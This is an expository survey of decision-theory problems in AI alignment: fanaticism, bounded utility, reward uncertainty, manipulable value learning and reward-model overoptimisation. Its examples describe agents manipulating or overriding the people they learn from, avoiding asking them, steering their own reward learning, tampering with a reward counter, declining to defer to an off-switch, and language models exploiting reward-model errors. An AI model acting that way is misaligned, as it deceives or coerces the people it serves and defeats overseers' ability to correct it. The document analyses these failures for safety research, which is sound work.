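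de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that interact with their environment repeatedly. One such agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general learner, which considers every computable environment. If utility depends on the agent's whole sequence of perceptions and a computer can find sequences with ever higher utility, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, it is always undefined. de Blanc mentions several ways out, such as considering fewer environments or basing utility on something other than perceptions, and suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest.

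### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty does not depend on expected utility or on any particular way of assigning probabilities. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. The trade seems well worth the risk. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1%.

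| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 0.5 |
| 6,905 | 10^6905 | about 0.001 |
| 50,000 | 10^50000 | about 2 × 10^-22 |

After 50,000 trades, the person will almost certainly die that night. Every trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must handle such cases in at least one of three unwelcome ways.

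A theory of how to rank gambles must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. It is timid if, at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight drop in probability. It is reckless if, for any sure payoff and any tiny probability, some larger payoff at that probability is better. It is non-transitive if A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough payoff can always justify one more slight drop in probability. Finitely many slight drops lead from certainty to any probability above zero, so if the theory is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the sure payoff, which makes the theory reckless. Recklessness is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism.

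Hanson's and Karnofsky's replies don't help here, because the story fixes the probabilities and nobody has to judge whether the devil is honest. Giving up transitivity would let the person approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But a person with such preferences would also give up a little to swap the last ticket for the first and then start trading again, losing a little more each time. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour this option, though they think it is fair to take it more seriously given the problems with the other two.

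### Putting a limit on utility

For an agent that maximises expected utility, being timid means having a utility function with an upper limit. Suppose no number of extra happy days can be worth more than a million units to Pascal. At odds of one in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's best possible offer is worth 10^-10 units, so Pascal keeps his wallet. An upper limit also gives the St Petersburg game a finite expected utility, which is only 41 if payoffs stop rising at 2^40, or about a trillion.

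A limit makes some long shots unattractive, but not all. If the limit is M and paying costs C, the agent can still accept any chance greater than C/M, so a limit of 10^20 would not have stopped Pascal from paying. Ordinary caution about risk cannot replace the limit. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, a cautious agent gives good outcomes less weight than their probabilities, but the weight stays above zero, so a large enough payoff still makes the gamble attractive.

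Beckstead and Thomas give several examples of what a limit costs. Suppose that 10^10 years of happy life bring a person almost to the limit, and that a coin toss decides between happiness and misery:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Gamble B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The additional years in gamble B add almost nothing to utility, so the extra second of misery can outweigh them. Gamble A is then better, which is hard to believe when both outcomes are equally likely.

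When utility measures the value of the whole world, the limit also makes present choices depend on distant events. If there were already enough happy lives in remote galaxies long ago, the world would be close to the limit, and freeing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would hardly improve it. A limit can even create new reasons to gamble on small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was good too. A policy that helps a few people if the historians are wrong might then be better than one that helps everyone alive if they are right, because help noticeably raises total utility only if the past was terrible.

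A less obvious form of the limit appears in work on AIXI. The standard AIXI agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, instead give it a utility function over entire histories of actions and perceptions, so it can pursue many other goals. They require the function to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of an endless history determines the history's utility as closely as one likes. They prove that the agent has an optimal policy under this condition.

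The agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, so every continuous utility function over its histories is bounded. Continuity requires that a long enough beginning of a history approximately determine its utility. If utility were unbounded, some infinite history would have no such beginning, because every beginning, however long, could still lead to arbitrarily high utility. De Blanc's problem therefore can't arise for this agent, but only because continuity already limits its utility.

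Wyeth and Hutter also give an example in which limiting utility isn't enough to guarantee a best plan. An agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it presses, and it does not discount later rewards. Its utility never exceeds 1, so every plan has a finite score. But pressing one step later always earns slightly more, and never pressing earns nothing, so no plan is best.

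### Ignoring very small probabilities

An agent could instead leave utility unlimited and treat sufficiently unlikely outcomes as if they couldn't happen. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends it, calls it Nicolausian discounting. With a threshold of one in a million, Pascal would ignore the mugger, and the dying person would stop trading with the devil after at most about 13,800 trades.

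*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) discusses Monton's argument for ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Monton points out that maximising expected value works well on average over a great many gambles, but a person lives only once and makes relatively few decisions. Pascal would need to be mugged about 10^16 times before he could expect to receive the promised reward once. Wilkinson finds this fairly convincing for choices about one's own life. He argues that moral choices are different because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, whose gambles can average out together even if each person's do not.

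The philosopher Nicholas Smith's argument is the other one. He argues that real people can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any rule for them has to tolerate small errors. Since they may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, they should also be allowed to ignore outcomes with a probability below some small number ε. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need the same tolerance. If people may ignore probabilities below ε, they may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything.

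The simple version of the threshold also has a technical flaw, because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50% chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in a vast number of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so an agent that ignored each of them would ignore the whole offer. Beckstead and Thomas suggest instead that the agent rank a gamble's possible payoffs from worst to best and ignore a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties.

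The repaired rule still changes abruptly at the threshold. If one gamble could create 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the threshold, and another could create a single life with a probability just above it, the first would be no better than the second. Above the threshold, the original problem remains. With a threshold of 0.00001, the agent would still give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough finite payoff. An agent that judges each action separately could also take a million actions that each have a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, ignoring the risk each time, even though together they would have a 63% chance of causing at least one death.

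### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the conclusion that the other replies try to avoid. He defines fanaticism as the claim that for any probability above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that getting V with that probability is better than getting v for certain. His main example is a donor with $2,000, who can either save one life for certain by paying for malaria nets or fund research into an exotic form of computing. The research has a chance of perhaps 1 in 10^100 of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. Someone who accepts fanaticism should fund the research, even if the number of lives is finite, as long as it is large enough.

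Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson argues that intuitions about small probabilities are a poor guide. In one study he cites, many people judged an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when it had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

He also gives a version of the step-by-step argument from the devil's trades, but admits that its opponents could deny that a larger payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability. His other arguments are meant to show that this denial has worse consequences. Someone who rejects fanaticism must either rank gambles inconsistently across pairs that differ only in scale, or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings must also depend on events they can't affect, such as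 how well life went in ancient Egypt. In some cases, they must even reject a ranking of two gambles that they already know they would accept if they learned more.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also argues against rejecting fanaticism altogether. According to Tarsney, the intuitions behind that rejection, taken in full generality, conflict with three very plausible principles. The first is that "better than" never runs in a circle, the second is a minimal principle about preferring options with better results, and the third is that any outcome could be made better or worse. Tarsney does not think this proves fanaticism, because a positive argument for even a weak version needs more contentious premises.

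Fanaticism has serious problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic can build a general version of the St Petersburg game without using expected utility. The fanatic starts with any payoff, then finds a second so large that a half chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so large that a quarter chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all these payoffs at those probabilities is better than every one of its possible results. The fanatic would therefore trade any winnings for another play, even though that could only produce another result of the same kind.

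A fanatic who thinks infinite payoffs are possible must also be willing to give up any finite payoff to pursue them. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that could use its resources either to build a utopia or to search for a way to produce infinite value. The search is hopeless, and the civilisation becomes more and more certain of this. But as long as it isn't completely certain, its fanatical members will keep devoting nearly all its resources to the search.

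### Finer values for infinite gambles

Some of the trouble with infinite gambles comes from writing every infinite total as ∞, which makes them all equal. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, instead uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of many different sizes. One of these, ω, is represented by the sequence 1, 2, 3, …. To value the St Petersburg game, Ord adds up the contributions of all payoffs up to 1, then up to 2, then up to 3, and so on. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, and this sequence also represents an infinite number, roughly the base-2 logarithm of ω. A half chance of playing the game is then worth half as much as playing it, and expected values can be compared in the usual way again.

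Ord concludes that infinite expected values are a weak reason to limit utility. A limit changes how an agent ranks ordinary finite options, a serious drawback when the problem with infinity may be merely technical. Ord's argument doesn't affect Bostrom's mugging, in which every number is finite, and Ord acknowledges that the new theory is fanatical.

The method has other gaps. The value of the St Petersburg game changes if one adds up its terms in a different order, and the game is still worth more than any amount it can pay. When a sum swings between larger and larger positive and negative totals, as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … does, the method may not determine whether the result is above or below zero. An agent in de Blanc's theorem whose utilities are unbounded in both directions could face such sums. Ord's best guess is that the answer to fanaticism is to limit what morality can demand. On this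 view, a person might be allowed to turn down a long shot even if it is the better option.

People who are unsure whether utility has a limit may find fanaticism hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who thinks value is probably bounded but gives a little credence to a theory on which it is not. Suppose this person and each theory rank options by expected utility. Suppose also that the person always follows the theories when they agree, and follows the others when some are indifferent. A theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights. If one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so the person must be a fanatic despite thinking fanaticism is probably wrong. Some philosophers avoid this result by saying that people should act only on the theory they find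 most likely.

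## Agents that are unsure which reward function is right

Designers who don't trust any single reward function can give a planner several candidates, each with a probability of being right, and let it learn which one matches what people want. *Value learning*, a page on the forum LessWrong, traces the idea to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions and updating their probabilities as it interacts with the world. Such an agent has a reason to ask people what they want. But it still has to act while it is unsure, and the usual way of choosing actions under that uncertainty again gives very large rewards too much influence.

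### Averaging favours the largest numbers

For each plan, the agent multiplies its utility under each candidate by that candidate's probability and adds up the results. Suppose function A ranges from 0 to 10 and has probability 0.999, while function B ranges from 0 to 1,000,000 and has probability 0.001. One plan earns the maximum on A and nothing on B, and another does the reverse:

- Plan for A: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99
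- Plan for B: 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

The agent chooses the plan for B, although it is 99.9% sure that this plan is worthless. It would make the same choice if the probability of B were anything above about 1 in 100,000. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) points out that maximising expected reward over several candidates is equivalent to planning with their average. The agent therefore behaves like one that is certain of the single function 0.999A + 0.001B, and its uncertainty does not make it cautious.

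Rescaling B to run from 0 to 1 would not change the preferences it expresses on its own. On that scale, however, the plan for B is worth 0.001, and the agent does not choose it. The decision depends on the relative size of the two functions' units, which the preferences do not determine. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a LessWrong post, concludes that a weighted sum of utilities has no meaning until someone fixes those units.

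Philosophers face the same problem with moral theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* considers a person who is unsure whether to maximise average or total wellbeing. If the two theories have equal stakes in a world of one person, the total view determines almost every real choice, because its stakes grow with the population. If they have equal stakes in a world of 10^100 people, the average view does. Either theory can dominate even when the person thinks it is much less likely to be right.

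An agent that could get a reliable answer from people about which function is right might still not ask. If asking doesn't reduce the reward it can achieve, the agent expects 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,009.99 from asking, compared with 1,000 from pursuing B at once. But if the delay lowers the best achievable score on B by 1%, the agent expects only 999.99 from asking, so it doesn't ask. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two broader reasons why an agent that is unsure of people's preferences might not defer to them. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn their actual preferences.

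Real answers are also rarely conclusive. If people's answer is a million times more likely when A is right, B's probability falls to about one in a billion, and the agent chooses according to A. If the maximum reward under B were 10^10000 instead of a million, the answer would have to be about 10^9996 times more likely when A is right for the agent to do the same.

### When the agent can change the person

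Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from people's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone is not enough to determine what people want. A person who pursues some reward function perfectly acts exactly like a person who wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong. The agent can't choose between these explanations by preferring the simpler one, because they are about equally simple. It needs assumptions about human rationality that it cannot get from watching people.

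In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can change the behaviour it is interpreting. It can leave a person alone or override them, for example with propaganda, drugs or brain surgery, so that they act to maximise a reward function the agent chooses. The agent has two hypotheses about what the person wants. Under the ordinary hypothesis, the person's reward function stays the same whatever the agent does to them. Under the "twisted" hypothesis, which has a small probability ε, the new function becomes the person's correct reward function if the agent overrides them.

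If the person plans perfectly and the agent leaves them alone, both hypotheses give the same utility, V. Let H be the utility of the overridden person's behaviour under the new function, and L its utility under the original one. The agent gains by overriding the person when

εH + (1 − ε)L > V

Suppose ε = 0.001, V = 10 and L = 0, so that the override destroys everything the person originally wanted. The agent prefers it once H exceeds 10,000. If H is a million, overriding is worth 1,000, compared with 10 for leaving the person alone. With a milder override, where L = 9, the agent prefers overriding once H exceeds 1,009. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager.

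Their model limits the reward at each step to between −1 and 1, however, so H can be at most 100 over 100 undiscounted steps. If V is 60 and ε is still 0.001, the override raises the agent's expected utility only if L is above about 59.96, so the agent would give up almost none of what the person originally wanted. It still has a reason to take control, because it could pick a function that gives 1 whenever the person does what they would have done anyway. The person's behaviour then stays the same, but the agent's expected utility rises from 60 to 0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 60 = 60.04.

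The calculation also assigns the twisted hypothesis the same probability whichever function the agent picks. If ε fell at least as fast as H rose, larger prizes would not make overriding more attractive. Similarly, larger promises from the mugger would not sway Pascal if his doubts grew as fast as the promises.

When people make mistakes, the agent can gain by changing them even without the twisted hypothesis. Suppose a person could achieve 60 by their own standards but plans badly and achieves only 45. An agent that turns them into a perfect planner for their own reward function gains 15. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of an argument that a robot serving people's preferences shouldn't blindly obey irrational orders. They acknowledge that their model has no notion of mental integrity or self-determination, so nothing in it counts against taking over someone's decisions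 for their own benefit.

### Learning that the agent can steer

An agent can also influence what it learns without changing anyone's mind, by choosing whom to ask. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) described agents that manipulate how they acquire values. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the problem. In its example, a child doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept either parent's answer. The banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives a reward of 1, because banking is easier to succeed at. The child scores each plan with the function it will have learned by the end.

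If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother and expects a reward of 10. It would ask her even if doing so reduced the reward by 1 under both functions, because 9 is still more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. The child would then be choosing the option that both functions rate lower. Its choice also depends on the arbitrary units of the reward functions. If the doctor function gave 100 instead of 1, the child would ask the father.

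Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if facts about the environment alone determine which reward function is correct. The agent's actions can reveal those facts but can't change them. The child's learning process is uninfluenceable if the child believes that the parents agree but doesn't know what they will answer, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

A weaker condition, which they call unriggability, requires only that the agent can't change the average of the reward functions it expects to end up with. They prove that an agent meeting this condition never makes a choice that is certain to be worse according to every candidate reward function. It can still behave badly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded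 if its opponent wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one it wants to win, so the average doesn't change. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

To see these effects in trained agents, Armstrong and colleagues put the career example on a grid of 12 squares, where each move costs 0.1. The money and the stethoscope are each one step from the start, the father is one step away, and the mother is two. They trained a standard agent and a counterfactual one, which treats the mother's answer as correct whether or not it asks her. The table compares the best policies the agents learned, counting the mother's answer as the right one:

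| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true utility | Counterfactual agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will answer "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will answer "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
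| The parents agree, but the answer is unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent knows what answer it would get and avoids asking. Until it asks, its rule gives each career a probability of one half, and half of the banker's reward of 10 is still more than the doctor's full reward of 1. The environments are tiny and were built to bring out the problem, so the results confirm that the mathematics works as described but provide little evidence of how often other systems would behave this way.

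Some researchers doubt that a sensible system would have this flaw. In the comments on *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, a forum post about an agent that learns a person's goals by cooperating with them, one commenter argues that a designer would have to go out of their way to write a program with these problems. Another replies that designers can avoid the problem by writing the uncertainty into the utility function, with one switch for each candidate reward function and exactly one switch on. This works if the switches represent facts that the agent can't alter. If a switch records only the last answer the agent received, the agent again has an incentive to steer the answer.

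### Putting the candidates on a common scale

One response to the problem of units is to rescale the candidate functions before averaging them. The simplest method divides each function by its range, the difference between its highest and lowest values. In the opening example, the plan for A is then worth 0.999 and the plan for B only 0.001, so the agent acts on the likelier function.

But a range depends entirely on the two most extreme outcomes. *Statistical normalization methods* imagines Sophie, who is 99% sure of a theory that counts happy lives, where the best outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that says lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at the door, and lying would save her family. If the family has four members, saving them covers about 2 × 10^-10 of the first theory's range, whereas lying covers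 the second theory's whole range. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if she gives the second theory a probability of only 0.000001%.

An inflated reward distorts the range in the same way. Suppose function A counts parcels, and a robot can deliver at most 10 but could tamper with the counter to make it read 10^10000. After rescaling, ten honest deliveries are worth about 10^-9999 and tampering is worth about 1. The robot still prefers to tamper, and if it can't tamper, function B determines almost every choice between honest plans.

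Dividing by the standard deviation of a function's scores, known as variance normalisation, makes the method less sensitive to a few extreme outcomes. *Statistical normalization methods* tentatively favours it as the best way to give equally likely theories an equal say. But the agent then has to decide which options to count and how much weight each one gets. Suppose two equally likely functions score three plans:

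| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 10 | 0 |
| Plan Y | 0 | 10 |
| Plan Z | 0 | 5 |

Variance normalisation favours Y if the three plans have equal weight, but it favours X if the agent lists Y four times, in versions that differ only in the colour of a van, and gives each entry equal weight. Weighting plans by the agent's prior probabilities avoids this, because the four versions then share Y's weight, but it makes the result depend on the prior.

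Another problem with rescaling separately for each decision is that it treats every decision as equally important to every function. *Statistical normalization methods* proves that any such method can lead an agent to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in three separate choices. Rescaling once across all the decisions an agent might face avoids these cycles, but the agent will often have little idea where a given option falls in such a huge set. Functions could also be rescaled by the gap between their best policy and a random one. *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, a forum post, describes this as intuitively appealing but acknowledges that "random policy" is not well defined.

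An agent can avoid comparing the functions directly by letting them vote. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem, a family of dilemmas about harming one person to save others. In their "Nash voting", every moral theory gets the same voting budget for an episode, and the agent weights the votes by each theory's probability, so multiplying a theory's rewards by a million gives it no extra influence. But a theory also gets no extra influence when its stakes are high, and the agent may never choose a compromise that no theory ranks first. Variance normalisation can avoid both flaws, but adding an option can change which of the existing options the agent prefers. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that no deterministic voting rule can avoid every such defect without letting a single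 theory decide everything.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Instead of starting with a list of candidates, an agent can treat the reward function its designers wrote as a clue to the one they intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this approach as inverse reward design. They assume that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. In symbols, the probability that a designer with true reward function w* writes the function w is proportional to

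exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that w produces in training)

The number β represents how good designers are at writing reward functions. The agent uses the written function to infer the probability that each possible reward function is the true one.

The test of inverse reward design was Lavaland, a grid on which a robot had to reach a target while avoiding grass. The designer's training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass and had no lava, so the written reward function didn't penalise lava. A robot that took the function literally could drive straight through lava on a new map. With inverse reward design, the robot could infer that functions with very different values for lava would all have produced the same behaviour in training, so it had no reason to trust the written value. The method reduced how often robots entered lava, even when they had no lava sensor. It worked less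 well when a classifier first labelled each square as one of the terrain types known from training. The robot then had to infer from behaviour planned on those labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the raw sensor readings.

The robot avoided lava only because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it choose the path with the best worst-case score across a sample of likely reward functions, rather than the best average score. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to designers who write a separate reward function for each environment, but maximises the average score instead, which removes this protection.

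Worst-case planning stops a huge possible reward from dominating the agent's decision, but it needs a reference point to measure rewards against. Suppose one candidate reward function gives action 1 a score of 5 and action 2 a score of 3, and another gives them 1 and 2. Measured against action 1, action 2 scores −2 and +1. Its worst case is below the 0 that action 1 scores against itself, so the agent chooses action 1. Measured against action 2, action 1 scores +2 and −1, so its worst case is also below 0 and the agent chooses action 2. In Lavaland, comparing each path with average behaviour in training worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was because the new maps resembled the old ones, and expected the best reference point to vary with the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists comparison with a baseline as one of several ways to plan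 cautiously.

Absurdly large negative rewards can also control the agent's choices. If one sampled function assigns a plan a reward of −10^10000, the agent rejects that plan, however unlikely the function is. Sampling offers some protection, since a function with a probability of one in a billion has only about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing among 1,000 samples. In effect, the agent ignores very small probabilities, which has its own drawbacks.

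Even when caution works, it can keep a robot away from good things. The Lavaland robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as unfamiliar lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that such robots would need to ask their designers follow-up questions. The method also can't be expected to work unless the reward functions it considers include a reasonable approximation to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only weighted sums of measured features. If the robot had seen terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of those amounts probably couldn't have expressed what the designer wanted.

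### Learning that the agent cannot steer

The most direct way to stop an agent from steering its learning is to make sure its actions can't affect which reward function is right. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. An agent can't change the function that someone put there an hour ago, but if it is told to maximise the function that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. Designers can prevent this by telling it to maximise the function that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that about which function would otherwise have been there.

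The counterfactual agent in the grid experiments targets the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, which in this case was to walk straight to the mother. It therefore never needs to ask a question whose answer it already knows. *Value learning ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death*, a forum post, makes a similar point about an AI that is unsure whether to value cake or death. Once it knows that a person would answer "cake", it knows to value cake and has no reason to manipulate them. However, the designers have to choose the default policy. If they had chosen one that walks to the father, his answer would have been the correct one.

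The guarantee also depends on the agent's prior beliefs. With the same learning rule, the child can't influence the outcome if it believes its parents agree, but can choose its own career if it knows they don't. Suppose it wrongly believes they agree, when the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". It asks the father because he is nearer, fetches the stethoscope and scores −0.3 by the mother's standard. It has learned the wrong reward function and is certain of it, even though it hasn't manipulated anyone.

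Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that people almost always lose this protection if they can modify the learning process while the agent is running. Designers therefore have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is hard to reconcile with the reason for using a learning agent, which was that nobody could write down the right reward function beforehand.

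Uninfluenceable learning doesn't solve the problem of scale either. An agent that can't alter the probabilities of A and B still chooses the plan for B, because that plan has an expected reward of 1,000, compared with 9.99 for the plan for A. The agent may still override people. In Armstrong and Mindermann's calculation, ε is fixed, and the agent gains by bringing about the situation in which the unlikely hypothesis assigns a large reward, without making that hypothesis more probable.

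## How searching for the best plan selects overestimated rewards

The paperclip agent was right about its reward, since entering the new function would have earned it 10^10000 per step. A planner can also pursue a large reward that doesn't exist, because it can only estimate what its plans are worth, and some estimates are too high. When it compares many plans and picks the one with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one it has overestimated.

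### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) goes through that paper's simplest example, in which three plans are all truly worth 0. The planner's estimate of each plan contains a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate therefore overestimates its reward by 0.85 on average, or by 1.54 if there are ten plans.

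Suppose the planner chooses plan A because it has the highest estimate, and plan B is truly the best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's estimate, which on average equals B's true value. B's true value is at least as high as A's, so on average A's estimate is at least as high as A's true value. This holds even if the errors aren't normal or independent.

The overestimate shrinks as the plans' true values get further apart. In a 2007 correction to their article, Smith and Winkler gave figures for three plans worth −Δ, 0 and Δ. When Δ is 1, the planner overestimates its chosen plan by 0.54 on average and picks the best plan 73% of the time. When Δ is 3, the average overestimate falls to 0.07 and the planner picks the best plan 98% of the time.

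*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that if the errors are normal and equally large for every plan, the plan with the highest estimate is still the best bet, although the planner is too optimistic about it. The planner can choose the wrong plan when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on the first box is exact and reads 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest reads 60. All nine boxes actually hold 45 coins, so someone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

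### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The more often extreme errors occur, the further the highest estimate can be from the truth. The chance of an error above a given size falls extremely fast as that size grows if errors are normally distributed, but only as a power of the size if they follow a Pareto distribution. The table uses a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5, in which the chance of a draw above x is x^-1.5 for any x above 1. Each error is a draw minus 3, which makes the average error 0. Every plan's true value is 0.

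| Plans compared | Best estimate, normal errors (average) | Best estimate, Pareto errors (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 125 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 12,800 |

With normal errors, even a search over 10^100 plans would raise the highest estimate only to about 21. With Pareto errors, the highest estimate grows about a hundredfold each time the number of plans grows a thousandfold. Even if every Pareto error were 100 times smaller, the highest estimate among a million worthless plans would still be 128.

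Suppose one of the million plans is truly worth 10 and the planner estimates its value correctly. The planner will almost certainly choose that plan if the errors are normal, but if they are Pareto, about 21,000 worthless plans will look better.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function, such as e^-x or e^(-x/1000). The Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed and the normal distribution is light-tailed. Extreme errors therefore matter most when errors are heavy-tailed and the planner searches widely.

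### Errors in learned reward models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is an estimate. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model, usually a neural network, to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores higher.

The comparisons constrain the reward model's scores only for answers similar to the ones people saw. Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one. A reward model that adds one point per 100 words would fit these comparisons well. It would also give an answer of 100,000 words a score of 1,000, and no comparison in the data would contradict that score. The error does no harm as long as the language model never writes such an answer, but a search for high scores will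 favour any very long answers it finds.

The simplest such search is best-of-N, in which a language model writes N answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that at N = 64, about half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still have a serious flaw. If it is wrong only on the top 0.01% of answers, the flaw affects about 0.6% of choices at N = 64 but 63% at N = 10,000.

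The same pattern appears when developers train the language model against the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gap between the learned reward and the true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

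*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common remedy, averaging the scores of several reward models so that one model's peculiar errors count for less. This works best when the errors are independent and light-tailed. Averaging four models with independent normal errors halves the overestimate for the highest-scoring of 1,000 worthless answers, from 3.2 to 1.6. With the Pareto errors above, it lowers the typical overestimate only from 125 to about 80, because a single enormous error is still large after being divided by four. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the models share.

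### Catastrophic Goodhart

In RLHF, developers usually also penalise the language model for moving far from the original model. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the new model gives answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives it. Training aims to maximise the average score minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope that a model close to the original will mostly give answers that the reward model can score accurately.

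Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail completely. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some new model reaches the target within the limit. If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true value is light-tailed, the new model's answers can be almost no better than the original's.

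The proof constructs a new model that gives extreme answers slightly more often than the original. Suppose the original model's scores have the Pareto tail used above, with a one-in-a-billion chance of a score above a million. If a new model gives such answers one time in 10,000 and otherwise behaves like the original, its average score is about 300 higher, and its KL divergence from the original is about 0.001. If a second model instead gives answers that score above a billion one time in a million, its average score is about 3,000 higher, and its divergence is about 0.000016. The second model gains ten times as much with less than a fiftieth of the divergence. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 300 would require a divergence of at least 45,000.

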